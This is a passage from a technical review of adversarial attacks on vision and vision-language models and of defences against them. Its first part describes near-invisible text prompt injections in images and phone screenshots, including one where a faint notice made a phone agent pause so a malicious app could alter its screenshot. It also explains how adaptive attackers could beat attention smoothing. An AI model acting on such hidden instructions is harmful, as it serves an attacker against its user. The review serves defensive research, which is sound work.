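The attack worked less often when the text blended in better. It also depended on text size. With bright purple text at five fixed sizes, the success rate rose from 0% at the smallest to 37.9% at the largest.

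The 64% result is the highest rate that Nagaraja and colleagues report for text they consider hard to see. But they didn't ask people to look for the text, so it's unclear how many would have missed it. They also sent each photograph without a question from the user, so the hidden text was the only instruction, which probably made the attack easier.

Newer models can read much fainter text. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (July 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues displayed a harmless phrase over a phone screen at opacities from 2% to 20%. At 2% opacity, black text is only about 5 brightness steps darker than a white background. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the phrase in all 20 trials at every opacity. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once at 2%, and AutoGLM-Phone, a smaller model for controlling phones, read it in at least 18 of 20 trials.

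Zhang and colleagues also hid text in the colour information of an image while keeping its brightness the same. GPT-4o always read the text when it differed from the background by one step on a scale of 0 to 255. Claude Opus 4.5 needed two steps, and AutoGLM needed 11 or 15 to read the text reliably, depending on which of the two colour components contained it.

A one-step difference is no larger than a change to the lowest bit. GPT-4o could read it because the altered pixels formed letters, which it had learned to recognise. The same number of altered pixels in an arbitrary code would have meant nothing to it. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a tiny change can be meaningful to a model. The meaning depends on how the altered pixels are arranged rather than on how far attention spreads the change.

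It is less certain that people would miss the text. Zhang and colleagues relied on earlier research on human vision, according to which people generally can't see text below about 5% opacity under normal viewing conditions. They didn't test this with people themselves, and their opacity range extended well above this threshold. The models also received screenshots captured directly from the phone. Compression could make such faint letters unreadable, especially if they differ from the background only in colour.

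A model may also read a harmful request in an image correctly and still refuse it, as Balakrishnan and colleagues found with plain black text. The opacity test used a harmless phrase and checked only whether the model could read it, while Nagaraja and colleagues required the model to follow the instruction. They also tested an older model and used photographs, where texture can obscure faint letters. Their finding of at most 10% success with pixel-by-pixel blending is therefore compatible with the opacity test.

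Zhang and colleagues demonstrated one attack in which a nearly invisible notice caused a phone agent to wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave a malicious app more time to alter that screenshot. The demonstration shows that an agent can act on words its user is unlikely to see, but they don't report how often the faint notice alone worked.

A line of text normally covers many patches, and the language model may be able to read the words directly from those patches' tokens. These attacks can therefore work without a change in one patch spreading across the whole image. Swapping tokens between clean and altered screenshots would show whether the text's influence on the other patches contributes to the attack.

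## Defences that limit the influence of one patch

If a defence stops other tokens from giving one patch much attention, and the model then answers correctly even when the attacker can optimise a new patch against the defence, attention was probably carrying the attack. The attacker needs this chance because optimised patches are so fragile that a shift of one pixel can ruin them. A patch made for the original model might therefore fail on almost any altered model, whatever the alteration does to attention.

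A fair test of a patch defence needs an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises a new patch against it. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) notes that such attacks had already broken several patch defences that lacked a formal guarantee.

### Smoothing the attention weights

Gu and colleagues proposed a defence that acts directly on the key route. It divides every logit by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

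$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

If two tokens have logits of 5 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.993 in ordinary attention, where $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ it gets 0.924, and at $T = 5$ it gets 0.731. The drop is much larger when there are many other patches. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a patch whose logit rose by 5 got a weight of 0.43, but at $T = 2$ it would get 0.06.

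Smoothing also raises small weights. At $T = 2$, the weight of the second token in the pair rises from 0.007 to 0.076. A network that has learned to give damaged patches little weight would take in more of their content, so smoothing could make a ViT less resistant to natural corruption.

Gu and colleagues report that smoothing improved accuracy under patch attacks at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images, though they plotted these results without giving exact figures. Smoothing helped DeiT and LeViT but made little difference to Swin, whose local windows already limit a patch's reach. That pattern fits the view that global attention makes ViTs more vulnerable. However, they don't say whether they optimised new patches against the smoothed networks. If they reused the old ones, the improvement could just reflect how fragile the patches are.

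An adaptive attacker can also counter smoothing by raising the patch's logit further. At temperature $T$, the rise must be $T$ times as large to capture the same weight, so at $T = 2$ the patch in the example would need a rise of 10 instead of 5. Limits on the length of queries and keys may prevent this. If the largest possible rise were 8, the patch could still get a weight of 0.22, compared with 0.94 in ordinary attention. Smoothing makes a takeover harder but doesn't rule it out, and the patch can still influence the output through its value vector.

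### Masking the patch before attention can spread it

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a given size can change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof holds. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that uses such a patch, including an adaptive one, so researchers don't need to run attacks to establish it.

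Global attention makes such a proof difficult. After one layer, a single changed patch may have altered every token, so later steps can't rely on any token being clean. The defence has to remove the patch before the first attention layer or stop attention from spreading the change across the image.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, chose to remove it. Suppose the defender expects one square patch of up to 32×32 pixels, or 2% of a 224×224 image, in an unknown place. PatchCleanser's formulas then give 36 overlapping masks of 64×64 pixels, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides any such patch. The procedure is as follows:

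1. The classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label.
2. If they disagree, PatchCleanser takes each mask that produced a minority label, adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions, and classifies the image again each time.
3. If all 36 of these labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it rejects this minority label and tries the next.
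4. If it has rejected every minority label, it returns the majority label from the first round.

The defence certifies a clean test image by trying every combination of two masks on it. If the classifier is right every time, no allowed patch can change the final answer. One of the masks must hide the patch completely, which makes the attacked image identical to the clean one under that mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The first round therefore can't agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch will pass the second round, because every second mask then covers only clean pixels and the classifier is still right.

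Xiang and colleagues obtained these results with ViT-B on ImageNet:

| Largest patch | Share of image (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 22×22 | 1 | 66.4 |
| 32×32 | 2 | 62.1 |
| About 39×39 | 3 | 59.0 |
| 64×64 | 8 | 46.1 |
| 112×112 | 25 | 20.5 |

For the three smaller sizes, accuracy on clean images was about 84%, within about a point of the undefended network's 84.8%. The strongest attack by Lovisotto and colleagues used a 16×16 square, which fits easily inside the smallest patch in the table, and reduced an undefended ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1%. The two studies used different trained networks and test images, but that can't explain such a large difference.

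The masks remove the patch before attention operates, so this success doesn't show that the attack worked through attention. PatchCleanser also works with other architectures. Against a 2% patch, it certified 53.0% of images for a ResNet and 53.8% for an MLP network without attention. The ViT did better than both, even though ViTs were usually the easiest to fool with one optimised patch. Certification depends on recognising an image with parts missing, which ViTs do well.

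The guarantee holds only if the defender does not underestimate the size or number of patches. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one 2% patch but 45.8% for two 1% patches. The defence is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but only 44.3% of images were certified.

### Voting on narrow strips

Salman and colleagues' smoothed ViT separately classifies 224 vertical strips of the image, each 19 pixels wide, and returns the most common label. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ strips. At worst, it turns 50 votes for the winning label into votes for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. The patch cannot change the answer if the winning label leads by more than 100 votes.

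With ViT-B, this method certified 38.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image and classified 69.3% of clean images correctly. A convolutional network of similar size certified 28.1%. Global attention helps this defence because a transformer can drop the tokens for the hidden area and connect all the remaining ones in its first layer. But the smoothed ViT-B took 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images, compared with 0.95 seconds for the ordinary network.

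Guarantees from small regions can also disappear quickly as the patch grows. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested PatchGuard, an earlier defence of this type, with a ViT-B. It measured how many of the network's top-ranked labels a user would have to accept to be sure of including the correct one. For the median ImageNet image, this number was one for a 32-pixel patch and 1,000 for an 80-pixel patch, which is every label and therefore no guarantee.

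### Keeping a patch within its window

The other option is to restrict attention. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) divided the 196 patch tokens of a ViT-B into separate groups and allowed attention only within each group. This gives every token a small receptive field, meaning that only a small part of the image can affect it. Along each axis, the number of features that a patch of width $p$ can reach is at most

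$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil,$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field, $s$ is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. With groups of 2×2 tokens, both $r$ and $s$ are 32 pixels. A 32×32 patch can then reach two groups in each direction, which makes 4 of the 49 groups, or 16 tokens.

Even when the damage is confined, the classifier still averages the altered tokens with the others, so the prediction is not guaranteed. Without a further step, the windowed networks had a certified accuracy of zero, like the ordinary ViT. PatchCURE therefore applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the tokens after the last attention layer. Only the small final classifier has to run repeatedly, which saves most of the computation. The table shows the results for a 2% patch.

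| Network | Tokens a patch can reach | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 196 | 83.7 | 0 | 192 |
| PatchCURE, groups of 2×2 | 16 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158 |
| PatchCURE, single columns | 42 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182 |
| PatchCURE, pairs of columns | 56 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 190 |
| PatchCleanser | 196 | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in the original study, which used extra training data. PatchCURE with pairs of columns runs about as fast as an undefended ViT but loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy. PatchCURE can also apply the masks halfway through the network and use global attention in the remaining layers. When the first six layers used pairs of columns, clean accuracy rose to 81.8% and certified accuracy to 47.5%, but speed fell to 34 images per second.

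These proofs hold only if the groups stay completely separate until the masking step. Windowed encoders such as Qwen2.5-VL's don't keep them separate, because some of their layers still use global attention.

### The highest published figures

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim that a single round of masking gives much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. For ViT-B on ImageNet, they report certified accuracy of 77.6% against a 1% patch, 75.5% against 2% and 74.0% against 3%, with about 84% accuracy on clean images. Their masks overlap so that exactly six of them completely hide any possible patch. If the model's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

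The theorems in *CertMask* concern how many masks it takes to cover the patch and don't guarantee that this voting rule is safe. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch produce the correct label, a seventh also happens to produce it, and the patch makes every other masked copy produce the same wrong label. No label then appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the wrong majority. PatchCleanser has a second round because an attacker can manipulate the label of every copy in which the patch is still visible.

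CertMask's 75.5% is also close to the result for Minority Reports, an older defence with an easier task. Minority Reports uses one round of masking and raises an alarm when the labels disagree, but it doesn't recover the correct label. When Xiang and colleagues tested it for *PatchCleanser*, it certified 74.3% of images against a 2% patch. CertMask's figure may therefore measure how often it can detect an attack, not how often it can still give the correct label.

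The savings claimed in *CertMask* are also doubtful. For a 2% patch, its formula requires at least 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser uses 36 in its first round and often needs no second round on clean images.

PatchCleanser's figure of about 62% is therefore a safer reference point for a 2% patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels, still treats it as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers. *MRCert* (2026) uses PatchCURE as its leading example of a masking defence.

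### Detecting and suppressing patches in robot models

Certified defences protect classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so robot models, which produce a sequence of movements, need a different kind of defence. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (October 2026) tried to remove the effect of a patch from the internal state of two such models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, without retraining them.

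They first trained a sparse dictionary on a model's internal states. They then made an optimised patch appear and disappear during ten simulated tasks, and chose the feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. A separate linear probe detects the patch. When it does, the defence subtracts part of the chosen feature from every token $r$ that the model has computed from its input:

$$\tilde h_r = h_r - g\,\lambda\, z\, d$$

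Here $g$ is 1 if the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise, $z$ is the feature's activity, $d$ is its direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The patch appeared for 3 or 10 short intervals in the main tests and stayed visible throughout an additional test. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Patch | π0.5, no defence (%) | π0.5, defended (%) | SmolVLA, no defence (%) | SmolVLA, defended (%) |
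|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| 3 intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| 10 intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Each figure in the main tests comes from 500 trials. Of the four improvements, only the 6.4-point gain for π0.5 is larger than chance alone would usually produce. On SmolVLA, the defence reduced performance on clean tasks by more than it improved performance under attack. When the patch stayed visible, the defence didn't help either model, even with exact information about when the patch was present.

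When Horiba and colleagues suppressed the feature all the time, success on clean tasks fell to 35.2% for π0.5 and 19.0% for SmolVLA, so the models evidently use it for ordinary control too. Suppressing some randomly chosen features also helped π0.5 under attack, though less than suppressing this one.

The defence worked much better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. With ten appearances, this picture reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6% after the researchers trained a new probe on the gripper. The picture did more damage than the optimised patch. This strengthens Xu and colleagues' suspicion that patches can disrupt a robot by looking like part of its own arm.

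The probes detect a narrow range of patches. The one trained on the optimised patch detected every random-noise patch but only 5.7% of white patches and 2.2% of black ones, so it may respond mainly to noisy texture. Horiba and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack. An attacker with the model's weights could optimise a patch to disrupt the robot while keeping the probe's score low.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the mechanism, because the probe and the dictionary use an average over all the input tokens and the defence changes every token. The results show that the patch leaves a detectable trace, but they don't show whether its effect spread inside the vision encoder or entered the language model through the patch's own tokens.

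### Faint changes and written words

None of these defences offers a guarantee against a faint change to the whole image. A PatchCleanser mask for a 2% patch hides only about 8% of the pixels, and the other 92% still carry the change. Every strip in a smoothed ViT and every group of tokens in PatchCURE would also contain altered pixels.

Limiting how much attention one patch receives doesn't remove a change that every token already carries. Yudin and colleagues penalised large softmax derivatives, which helped only a little against such changes. Horiba and colleagues trained their probes on visible patches and didn't test faint changes.

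The certified defences cover only some attacks that use written words. Their guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, so it applies to a small word inside a 32×32 square. Many typographic attacks are larger, though, and a line of instructions can run across the full width of an image.

Smoothing attention might weaken the effect of words in an image, since some heads in CLIP give extra attention to patches that contain writing. But a word often spans several patches, which can together receive a large share of the attention even if no single patch receives much. Gu and colleagues tested smoothing only against optimised patches, not words. Switching off CLIP's text heads works better against words, but comes with no guarantee.

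In a complete vision-language model, masking may also hide text in the image, which users often want the model to read. PatchCleanser relies on exact agreement between labels, but a language model may describe 36 masked copies of the same clean photograph in 36 slightly different ways. A defender could avoid this mismatch by asking questions with a fixed set of answers, but would have to run the whole model at least 36 times per question.
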